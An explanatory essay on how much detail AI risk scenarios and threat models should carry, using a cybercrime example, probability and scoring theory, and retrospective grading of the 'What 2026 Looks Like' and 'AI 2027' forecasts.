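# How Detailed AI Risk Scenarios Should Be

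## What a risk scenario claims, from coarse to detailed

A risk scenario describes how something harmful might happen. Governments, companies and independent researchers write them about AI to plan policy, design safety tests, or convince others that a danger deserves attention. A scenario can name only the outcome, for instance that AI will make some kind of harm much worse, or it can also specify the mechanism, the people or systems responsible, the size of the damage and the date. Each added detail gives readers more to act on and check, but it could also turn out to be wrong.

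The granularity of a statement about the future is its level of detail, or how finely it divides the possibilities. A coarse claim would be true in many different futures, while a detailed scenario follows one course of events, with specifics such as actors, sequence, numbers or dates.

### Forecasts, scenarios and threat models

Futures scholars do not agree on what a scenario is. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) describes considerable confusion among them, which they admit, and traces complaints about it back to 1991.

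The clearest definitions come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) defines a forecast as indicating the outcomes its makers consider most likely. It defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. In the IPCC's sixth assessment round, *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking* again separates scenarios from predictions, projections and forecasts. *Scenario forecasting*, from an OTexts forecasting textbook, makes a similar distinction, noting that most methods are meant to predict a likely outcome, while any single scenario may have a low probability. People can therefore use forecasts to learn what to expect and scenarios to test whether a plan would survive.

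Writers on AI do not always keep to that division. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is presented as a scenario, but its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", which makes it a forecast in the form of a story. *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) uses the word as the climate panel does. It states that its scenarios are not predictions and leaves likelihoods out. Anyone judging a scenario should therefore check what its writer asserts, because the word "scenario" is used for both kinds of text.

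The term "threat model" comes from computer security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) as a systematic way to anticipate how attackers might use advanced AI to do harm, and to map the routes they could take. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as a type of risk modelling in which an adversary usually intends the harm. The paper defines risk modelling as scenario building (laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm) combined with risk estimation (judging how likely and how severe each scenario is).

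AI safety researchers use the term "threat model" more loosely. *Threat Models (AI)*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. It cites the researcher Rohin Shah, who says the ideal threat model combines an account of how people come to build human-level AI with an account of how that AI leads to catastrophe. No one in such a story has to intend harm. Both uses of the term fit a broader definition, which is a description of who or what could cause a harm, how, and under what conditions, written to guide defences.

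A threat model is a claim that a route is open to attackers, not that anyone will take it. If defenders read it and close the route, and no attack follows, the threat model has served its purpose, whereas a forecast of the same attack would be wrong.

Most writing about AI risk takes one of four forms. The first is a single dated story, such as *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional AI company from 2025 onwards. The second is a set of contrasting scenarios, such as the Government Office for Science's five futures, which combine six uncertainties, including capability and adoption, in different ways. The third is a general argument, which infers a danger from broad features of AI without specifying how it would come about. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI and the far future, points out that disagreement over which scenarios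 are plausible weakens only the case that rests on specific scenarios. The fourth is a stepwise risk model, which breaks a harm into parts and estimates each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, combines the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each success into an expected yearly loss.

### One claim at four levels

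Cybercrime is a convenient example because official bodies have published claims about it at several levels of detail. The four versions below describe the same danger, and each keeps everything in the previous version.

1. AI makes cybercrime considerably worse by 2030.
2. AI does so by lowering the skill that an attack needs, so that more groups attack.
3. Organised criminal groups, helped in this way, cause reported annual losses to double by 2028.
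4. The claim also names the kind of AI model the groups use, the sector they hit, and the quarter in which losses pass the double mark.

Level 1 rules out only futures in which cybercrime holds steady, falls, or grows for reasons largely unrelated to AI. How much growth it requires is unclear, because "considerably" sets no threshold. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similarly coarse claim in May 2025. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and that threats would become more frequent and more intense as a result.

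Level 2 also rules out a future in which AI helps groups that were already good at this do great damage, while newcomers still fail. That future is plausible. In January 2024 the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* described both patterns, for different kinds of attack: AI lowers the barrier to simpler attacks for novice criminals, while more sophisticated uses stay with those who have good data, expertise and money. A statement's content is how much it rules out, so level 2 has more content than level 1.

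Level 3 adds a number to the claim, so it needs a baseline. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which totals the complaints that victims of internet crime file with the bureau, gives losses of $10.3 billion for 2022 and $20.9 billion for 2025, so reported losses doubled in three years. Doubling again between 2025 and 2028 would take growth of 26% a year, the same rate as in 2025. On magnitude alone, the level 3 claim requires little more than the trend continuing. It would be false if losses rose more slowly or didn't double until 2029.

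The cause is the more demanding part of level 3. The claim would be false if losses doubled on schedule through ordinary investment fraud, with AI playing a small part. Complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related came to $893 million in 2025, about 4% of the total. Other agencies' accounts are very different. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, reported a surge in which AI-related losses were doubling. The gap may partly reflect real differences between regions, but some of it probably comes from what each agency counts as AI involvement, so a writer who makes a level 3 claim has to say which count applies.

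Level 4 rules out nearly all the futures that the other three levels allow. The same groups could double the same losses by the same means, and the claim would still be false if they hit a different sector or reached the mark three months late. The FBI's headline series, which serves as the baseline, gives yearly totals, so checking a claim about a single quarter would require a different count.

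### The dimensions of detail

The four versions differ in several respects at once, and it helps to pull these apart.

| Level | Outcome | Mechanism | Actor | Magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More cybercrime | AI, by any route | Anyone | "Considerably" | By 2030 |
| 2 | More cybercrime | Less skill needed | More groups | "Considerably" | By 2030 |
| 3 | Higher reported losses | Less skill needed | Organised criminal groups | Double | By 2028 |
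| 4 | Higher reported losses, with a named sector hit | Less skill needed, through a named kind of model | Organised criminal groups | Double | A given quarter |

A claim can be detailed on one dimension and coarse on another. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC sorted attackers into three classes by skill and resources, and went through five activities for each, from reconnaissance to data theft. The assessment is quite detailed about actor and mechanism, but it rates magnitude only on a verbal scale from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift", on which "moderate uplift" ranks below plain "uplift". The Frontier Model Forum wants a detailed threat scenario to specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It does not ask for a date, which makes sense for a text meant to guide defences.

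The IPCC uses a related measure, comprehensiveness, which depends mainly on how many aspects of a system a description covers and only secondarily on how detailed it is about any one of them. A projection of a single quantity can be given to several decimal places and still cover much less than a plain narrative.

Detail should be kept separate from numerical precision. A scenario can be extremely detailed, naming the attacker, the route, the victim and the order of events, without containing any numbers. The FBI's figure for AI-related losses, $893,346,472, is exact to the dollar, but it includes only what victims chose to report, and an unknown number never do, as CyberScoop noted in *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The FBI also warns that its figure for ransomware losses is artificially low, partly because some victims give no amount. A writer who expects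 the $20.9 billion in total cybercrime losses to roughly double gains nothing by predicting $41.8 billion.

Confidence, a separate property, is how probable the writer thinks the claim is. The NCSC's confidence is easy to see because it uses a fixed vocabulary of probability. It called the coarse claim that threats would become more frequent and more intense almost certain. It called the narrower claim, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged, only a "realistic possibility".

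Readers easily mistake detail for confidence. *AI 2027* tells its story period by period, and its title names a year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note clarifying that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of human-level AI when they published. Their median dates, with even odds of earlier or later arrival, were somewhat further off.

### The conjunction rule

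Coarse claims and high confidence tend to go together, and the reason is a piece of elementary probability. The probability that two things are both true is never higher than the probability of either one. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last factor cannot exceed 1. For example:

- Chance of rain tomorrow: 30%.
- Chance of rain and a west wind, if 60% of rainy days have a west wind: 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%.

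The rule applies to the cybercrime example because each level includes everything claimed at the level before it, so a person cannot consistently give level 4 a higher probability than level 3. How far the probability drops depends on the added detail. Specifying an exact quarter lowers the probability a great deal, while adding something that was nearly certain anyway, such as that some of the criminals will use a chatbot, barely changes it.

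The rule ranks two claims only when one contains the other. If level 3 left out the skill mechanism and mentioned only organised groups, AI and a doubling of losses, it could well be more probable than level 2. A detailed claim can also be likely. For example, the claim that criminals will attack at least one hospital with ransomware next year is more specific than the claim that cybercrime will vanish, and far more likely.

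### Hit rate, Brier score and logarithmic score

Once the dates have passed, someone can grade the claims. The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of claims that came true. It ignores confidence, so a forecaster who thought each event barely more likely than not gets the same credit as one who was nearly sure.

The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. A common later version counts only the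 event itself and runs from 0 to 1, which halves every score for a yes-or-no question. Two published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In an example from Zhang and Ding's *Scoring Rules*, a forecaster who gave snow a 30% chance scores about −1.2 if it snows, while one who gave it 10% scores about −2.3. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this score penalizes forecasters much more heavily than the Brier score does when they dismiss something that then happens. Under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that the forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score,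 respectively.

None of these measures rewards detail. A forecaster who makes only level 1 claims and gives each a 95% probability may score very well while telling a defender very little. Brier knew this problem from meteorology, where one of the main objections to grading forecasts was that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful.

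## Weighing probability against content

A forecaster who makes only safe claims is like a scientist who wants theories to be as probable as possible. The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that such a scientist would end up saying almost nothing. Other philosophers and psychologists have since proposed formulas for how much probability to give up in exchange for more content. Each formula contains a weight that somebody has to choose. For a threat model, it is best to base that weight on the decision the model is meant to guide.

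### Popper and Carnap

Popper identified the content of a statement with the observations that would refute it. The claim that all planets move in circles has more content than the claim that all planets move in ellipses, because it is more precise. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so any orbit that refuted the claim about ellipses would also refute the claim about circles, while an elliptical orbit that was not a circle would refute only the claim about circles. The claim about circles would have still more content if it covered all heavenly bodies and not just planets.

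The more a statement says, the lower its "logical probability", Popper's term for how probable a statement is by virtue of its form, before any evidence comes in. In a note to the English edition, he wrote, "If you value high probability, you must say very little", and added that saying nothing would be better still. He observed that palmists and soothsayers make predictions so cautious and imprecise that they are very likely to come true, which is why they get no credit when one does.

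A claim that rules out a great deal can become very probable once people have tested it, although the conjunction rule holds whatever the evidence. Popper advised looking for claims that have a lot of content and have survived serious attempts to refute them.

Rudolf Carnap did not dispute that claims with more content tend to be less probable. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) measured the information in a sentence by its content. The disagreement was over how to measure the support that evidence gives to a claim. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap equated this "degree of confirmation" with one kind of probability.

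Popper thought that equating confirmation with probability was a plain mistake, and he used a die to show it. Suppose someone learns that a throw came up even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of "not a six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports a six, yet "not a six" is still twice as probable. If confirmation were the same as probability, the evidence would confirm "not a six" more strongly, even though it counts against that claim.

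The example shows that a rise in probability differs from a high probability, but it is a weaker objection to how Carnap meant probabilities to be used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he thought people should hold beliefs in numerical degrees instead of accepting some claims and rejecting others, and should then choose the action with the highest estimated utility. Someone who does this can give level 3 a probability, say 20%, and ask what preparation that chance justifies, without deciding whether the claim is bold enough to be worth believing. Carnap's system could give universal laws a probability of zero however much evidence supported them, but that problem doesn't apply to a claim about cybercrime in 2028, because it isn't a universal law.

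Carnap's approach seems better for someone who has to act, but somebody must first write down the claims that need probabilities. A person who considers only level 1 will get a sound probability for it and learn nothing about which defences to buy. Popper's demand for content matters at that first step, when a writer chooses which claims to include.

### The four levels in bits

To see how large the trade-off can be, suppose a forecaster gives the four levels of the cybercrime claim probabilities of 0.8, 0.55, 0.2 and 0.01. These numbers are made up.

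The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives two measures of content that Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined. One is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the claim. The other is log₂(1/p), which is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used a prior that made all possible states of the world equally likely. If we use the forecaster's current probabilities instead, the bits measure how much a reader who shared those probabilities would learn from finding out that the claim was true. The four levels carry about 0.3, 0.9, 2.3 and 6.6 bits.

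Adding the two quantities, as probability plus some weight times bits, works badly. Level 1 scores highest if the weight is below about 0.125 and level 4 if it is above, so no weight makes level 2 or level 3 score highest. The problem is that a sum counts all of a claim's content even if the claim is false. A story with 6.6 bits of content would get the full 6.6 bits even if it never happened, though readers would not have learned that much from it.

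It makes more sense to count a claim's content only when the claim is true. For illustration, a simple rule multiplies the claim's probability by its content in bits raised to a power k, where a higher k puts more weight on content.

| Level | Probability | Bits | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
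| 2 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 2.93 |

Level 1 scores highest when content has no weight, level 2 when k = 1, level 3 when k = 2, and level 4 when k = 3. Small errors in the probabilities can also change which level scores highest. At k = 1, raising level 3's probability from 20% to 22% would put it ahead of level 2. Two people who agree on every probability in the table could still recommend different levels because they chose different values of k, and no fact about cybercrime would settle which value is right.

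### Levi's degree of boldness

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi treated the acceptance of an answer as a kind of bet, in which a person risks error in order to gain information. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the theory. The inquirer first divides the question into answers that exclude one another and cover every possibility. They can then accept one of these answers, or a looser one such as "red or white", or stay with what they already know. The value of accepting an answer A is a weighted average of its probability and its informational value, which simplifies to

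value of A = Q(A) − q × M(A)

Here Q(A) is the probability that the inquirer assigns to A. M(A) is the share of the question that A leaves open, so a vague answer has a high M and is penalised more. The weight q, from 0 to 1, is the inquirer's boldness. Someone with q = 0 never goes beyond what they already know. Levi capped q at 1 because someone with a higher q could prefer contradicting themselves to suspending judgement.

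Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. The inquirer gives red a 90% chance and white 9%, and each colour counts as a third of the question. At q = 0.3, "red" is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 and "red or white" is worth 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, so the inquirer should say "red". A more cautious inquirer, with q below 0.27, should keep white open. At q = 0.2, for example, "red" is worth 0.83 and "red or white" is worth 0.86.

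Levi's weight therefore belongs to the inquirer, and two reasonable people can have different ones. The division of the question belongs to the inquirer too, and it can matter just as much. The four levels split the future of cybercrime into five separate outcomes:

- not even level 1 comes true: 20%
- level 1 comes true, but not level 2: 25%
- level 2 comes true, but not level 3: 35%
- level 3 comes true, but not level 4: 19%
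- level 4 comes true: 1%

If each outcome counts as a fifth of the question, an inquirer using Levi's formula rejects any outcome with a probability below q/5. A fairly bold person with q = 0.6 rejects everything under 12%. This person therefore rejects only level 4 and leaves the rest open, including the possibility that cybercrime gets no worse. Suppose the same person is instead asked only whether level 1 will come true. "Yes" and "no" each count as half the question, so the cut-off rises to 30%. "No" has only a 20% chance, so the person rejects it and accepts level 1, even though their evidence and boldness have not changed.

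This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a formula to set the level of detail. A writer who starts with a yes-or-no question will tend to assert a coarse claim, while one who starts with a list of possible courses may decline to assert the same claim. The writer has to choose the question before applying Levi's theory, which can't determine that choice.

### What people prefer to hear

Levi described how a careful inquirer should choose. Yaniv and Foster studied which estimates people prefer. In the three studies in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), participants ranked estimates of unknown quantities. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, which was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the right answer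 was 159. Only the wide estimate includes it, but 90% of the participants thought the narrow one was better.

Yaniv and Foster explained this with a model in which people balance an estimate's accuracy against its informativeness, which falls as the interval widens. They measured error by dividing the distance from the truth to the middle of the interval by the interval's width, so the same miss counts for more in a more precise estimate. The error is 14/10, or 1.4, for "140 to 150" and 28/2, or 14, for "130 to 132", which is both narrower and further from the truth. In this model, people can prefer a narrow interval that just misses the truth to a very wide one that contains it.

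The audience in these studies gave weight to content, but it had nothing at stake in the answer. Someone who used the narrow estimate to order one chair per delegation would have been at least nine chairs short, though the wide estimate would not have helped much either. These preferences show what people find satisfying in an answer, which is only loosely related to what would help them decide.

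The 1997 paper studied people who produce estimates. Three groups of about 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose between ready-made scales, such as centuries, decades and single years, and answered as if a friend had asked. The second gave intervals that they were 95% sure contained the truth. The third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The intervals contained the right answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. To reach 95%, the typical person in the second group would have had to make their intervals 17 times wider.

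Asking for near-certainty did not produce significantly wider intervals than asking for an answer that felt comfortable. So the way the question was put mattered less here than it does in Levi's theory, and people seem to have applied their own idea of suitable precision. Each person still tended to make larger errors on the questions where they gave wider intervals, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. The width of an expert's range is therefore a reasonable hint about the likely size of the error, but the range may not contain the true value.

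Yaniv and Foster point out that people can reward an estimate for being informative as soon as they hear it, but can reward accuracy only once the facts are known. For a scenario about 2030, that takes several years, so its writer is probably under more pressure to add detail than someone answering a trivia question. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise an answer to give, and found that they often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. When people were allowed to answer "don't know", they could avoid the conflict between being informative and being accurate. A scenario writer can do the same for each part of a claim, for example by specifying the mechanism and saying that the date is unknown.

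### Good guesses

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) defends the habit of giving up some probability for content. It starts with Latif, an imaginary student with offers from four law schools. Past students in his position went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. People find "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" sensible guesses about where he will go, but they find "not Yale" strange, although it has a 62% chance of being right.

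In Dorst and Mandelkern's account, a false guess is worth nothing and a true one is worth more if it rules out more of the possible answers. The expected value of a guess is

P × J^Q

where P is its probability, Q is the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, is the value that the guesser places on being informative. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its value is 0.38 × J^0.75. "Yale or Harvard" rules out two, so its value is 0.68 × J^0.5. The best guess changes as J rises:

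- J below 1.67: any of the four schools
- J from 1.67 to 2.80: Yale, Harvard or Stanford
- J from 2.80 to 10.25: Yale or Harvard
- J above 10.25: Yale

As with Levi, the guesser sets the weight. Dorst and Mandelkern do not think there is a correct J, and they say they are not trying to predict what a particular person will guess. They also find a flaw in Levi's formula. If the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, a bold enough inquirer using that formula would rank the contradiction "he will and he won't" above "he will". Their own formula avoids this because it gives a contradiction a value of zero and any possible answer a positive value. They use the same theory to explain why people sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, the error of ranking a detailed claim as more probable than a part of it.

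Under their theory, a guess cannot include one answer while leaving out a more probable one, because swapping the two would raise the guess's probability without reducing its content. On the five-way division of the cybercrime question, level 4 has a 1% chance, while "level 2 but not level 3" has a 35% chance and rules out just as many outcomes, so no value of J makes level 4 the best guess.

Level 4 can still be the best guess if the writer divides the question more finely. Suppose the possible answers are hundreds of separate stories, each with its own kind of model, sector and quarter, including many in which losses do not double. If none of the others has more than a 1% chance, level 4 is the best guess for anyone who values content very highly. But if the question is whether level 4 will happen, the best guess is no. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that conflicts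 like this are hard to avoid, because a person's best answer to a "which" question may disagree with their best answer to the matching yes-or-no question.

Calling a scenario "the most likely single story" can be accurate but uninformative. It means only that the scenario is more likely than other equally detailed ones, and all of them may be very unlikely. Readers need to know what the alternatives were before giving the claim any weight.

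### Details that could change an action

Levi, like Dorst and Mandelkern, leaves how much weight to give content to personal taste, which may be fine for guessing about law schools. Someone writing a threat model can do better, because the model has a practical purpose. A detail is worth including if it could change what somebody does.

Suppose that an organisation can afford one of two defences, which cost the same. The general defence, such as well-tested backups, prevents 60% of losses on every path, a path being one complete route to the harm. The specific defence prevents 95% of losses on one path and only 5% on all the others. Assume that an incident does the same damage whichever path it takes, and let p be the chance that trouble takes the path in question, given that trouble comes. The specific defence then prevents

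0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.90p

of the losses. This is more than 0.60 only if p is greater than 0.55/0.90, or about 61%.

That standard is demanding, because a path can be more likely than all the others combined and the general defence can still be the better choice. If new evidence raises the path's chance from 40% to 55%, the threat model becomes more informative but the recommendation stays the same. If the evidence raises it to 70%, the specific defence prevents 68% of losses and the organisation should switch to it.

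The overall chance of trouble does not appear in this calculation because it affects both defences equally. A coarse claim such as level 1 can help an organisation decide whether to spend anything on defence, but it doesn't give the chance of the path, which determines the choice between these two defences. The threshold also depends on which defences are available, so the same detail can settle the choice for one organisation and make no difference to another. If the general defence prevented only 40% of losses, the specific one would be better at any chance above 39%.

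A detail is load-bearing if the conclusion or recommended action would be different were the detail false. In the cybercrime example, the claim that AI lowers the skill an attack needs is probably load-bearing for a national agency. Defending against many new unskilled attackers requires basic protection across thousands of small organisations, while defending against a few experts with better tools requires stronger protection for the most likely targets. The quarter by which losses have doubled is unlikely to change anything for an agency that sets its budget once a year, but it might matter a great deal to an insurer about to set its prices. If the writer has no such reader in mind, the quarter is at best an illustrative detail, which makes the story concrete but is not meant as a prediction.

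Thinking about actions also helps in deciding how to divide the question, which Levi's theory leaves open. Two futures need separate entries if they call for different actions, and otherwise they can share one. This gives the writer a basis other than taste for choosing between five outcomes and several hundred.

The rule works less well when the options aren't already known. A detailed account of an attack may lead a reader to think of a defence nobody had listed. Writers should count that as changing an action too, but only if they can give some idea of what the new defence might be. Otherwise the exception would allow any detail.

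### Free information and costly detail

Detail can be useless, but for an ideal decider, free extra information never makes the expected result worse. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of the argument back to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The result holds because the decider can still do what they would have done without the information, and will change course only if it makes another action look better.

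Suppose the path has a 50% chance, so the organisation would buy the general defence and prevent 60% of losses. A free study will move the estimate to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. At 70%, the organisation would buy the specific defence and prevent 68% of losses. At 30%, it would still buy the general one and prevent 60%. On average it would prevent 64%, four percentage points more than without the study. A weaker study that could move the estimate only to 58% or 42% would neither help nor harm, because the organisation would buy the general defence either way.

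Good's result depends on conditions that often fail in practice. Schwarz rejects the general conclusion in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that looking at the evidence does not itself affect the outcome. A published threat model can violate this assumption, because attackers can also read about the weak path. The proof also assumes exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. That probably includes most people who think about AI risk, who would find it easier to give a path a range of 40 to 70% than a single figure.

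Detail is also not always evidence, and Good's theorem is about evidence. A writer who adds a calendar quarter to a scenario without any evidence for it is guessing. An ideal reader would discount the guess, but real readers may mistake it for knowledge, and either way they have to spend time on it.

Even well-supported detail takes work to research, check and keep up to date. That work is worth no more than the value of any change in action it leads to. If the organisation expects to lose $10 million without any defence, it should pay at most $400,000 for the study that could move its estimate to 70% or 30%. It should pay nothing for the study that could only move its estimate to 58%, because that wouldn't change its action.

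## How detailed AI scenarios have fared

Few long AI scenarios with specific dates are old enough to grade. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote two of the best known, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) and *AI 2027* (2025). A third is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). All three did fairly well on the general direction of events and worse on dates, money and what particular companies and governments would do. The sample is small and probably makes such scenarios look more accurate than they are, because people are more likely to grade a scenario that already looks impressive than one they have forgotten.

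### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's 2021 post sketched one possible version of each year from 2022 to 2026. He tried to write the most realistic future history he could and didn't offer each sentence as a separate prediction. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) nevertheless took 35 predictions from the first three years and graded each one.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
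|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The post's own totals row has 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, which doesn't match its yearly rows.)

Predictions about later years were less accurate. The grader also rated how hard each prediction was, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for something with no trend to go on. All the wrong predictions scored at least 3, so all of Kokotajlo's clear errors were in claims that went beyond the expert consensus of the time.

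Specific technical claims generally did better than claims about society. Two of the most impressive hits were the predictions that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of 2023 and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One of the worst misses was the prediction that hype about AI would begin to fade in 2024 as growth in chatbot users slowed. Another was that many new chip factories would ease the chip shortage. The grader counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

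Some of Kokotajlo's predictions were wrong only about the date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by his later co-author Scott Alexander, lists three errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had predicted mid-2024. AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, but he had predicted 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. Kokotajlo's forecast would have helped someone prepare for export controls "at some point in the next few years", but not if they had relied on the mid-2024 date.

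The grading was rough, taking about an hour and relying mostly on intuition. The grader first checked the training-run figure against a model that had used less than a tenth as much computation, then switched to one that had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a reader's suggestion. He also changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*. The counts are good enough to show that the post did much better than guesswork, but the difference between 50% and 44% means very little.

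### The pace multiplier

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers, which allows a different kind of grading. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario. For the numerical claims, they used a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. A multiplier of 0.5 means that progress was half as fast as the scenario depicted.

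Company valuations give a rough example of how to compare the pace of *AI 2027* with that of real events. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so on this simple count reality moved at about a third of the scenario's pace.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Across the individual predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo found a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. When they averaged within each category first and then across categories, they got between 58% and 66%. They preferred the second method and reported roughly 65%.

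The gap arises because averaging over items gives compute nearly half the weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven compute predictions are on pace and eight others, spread over four more categories, are at half pace. The average over items is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%, while the average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

They preferred categories because most of their uncertainty is about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of compute, rather than about compute itself, and they can track those abilities more directly. This seems sensible, and it gave them the less flattering result. But they also had to choose the categories, much as an inquirer in Levi's theory chooses how to divide a question, and different categories would have given a different number.

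The choice of figure changes the projected dates. *AI 2027* depicts a "takeoff", the stretch from full automation of coding to superintelligence, that lasts from January to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, the median over items, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, finishing almost a year earlier.

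This arithmetic assumes that the multiplier stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect it to, because they thought growth in compute and research staff would slow. After adjusting for that, they moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A constant multiplier is also hard to apply to a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, since a short delay before the feedback begins could delay everything after it, or the feedback could make up the lost time.

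### The results for 2025

| Claim | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

One of the scenario's clearest misses was its prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI repairs faults in real software. It predicted that the best score, 72% at the start, would rise by 13 percentage points by mid-2025, but the score rose by only 2.5. The revenue prediction was close, with actual revenue slightly higher. Compute was mostly on pace, although no company appeared to have done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025.

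For one measure, the result depends on which version of the prediction is graded. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this "time horizon" was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they had published with the scenario, which contained an error and showed a steeper curve. There is a good case for grading the graph, because a reader in April 2025 could only have acted on that, though the model trajectory is a better test of what the writers believed.

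AI sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted, partly because the scenario started from too high an estimate of "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes the software side of that research. By February 2026, the writers had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. A long scenario carries a mistaken starting estimate into every later period.

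Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative claims to be on pace. The scenario predicted computer-using assistants that could order a burrito but struggled to attract many users, and specialised coding agents that were starting to change the programming profession. Both predictions were about right. OpenAI demonstrated an agent booking a trip, but few people adopted such agents. Anthropic's coding agent had annualised revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025. The prediction that people would instruct coding agents through office chat programs such as Slack didn't hold up especially well, but it was illustrative and no other prediction depended on it.

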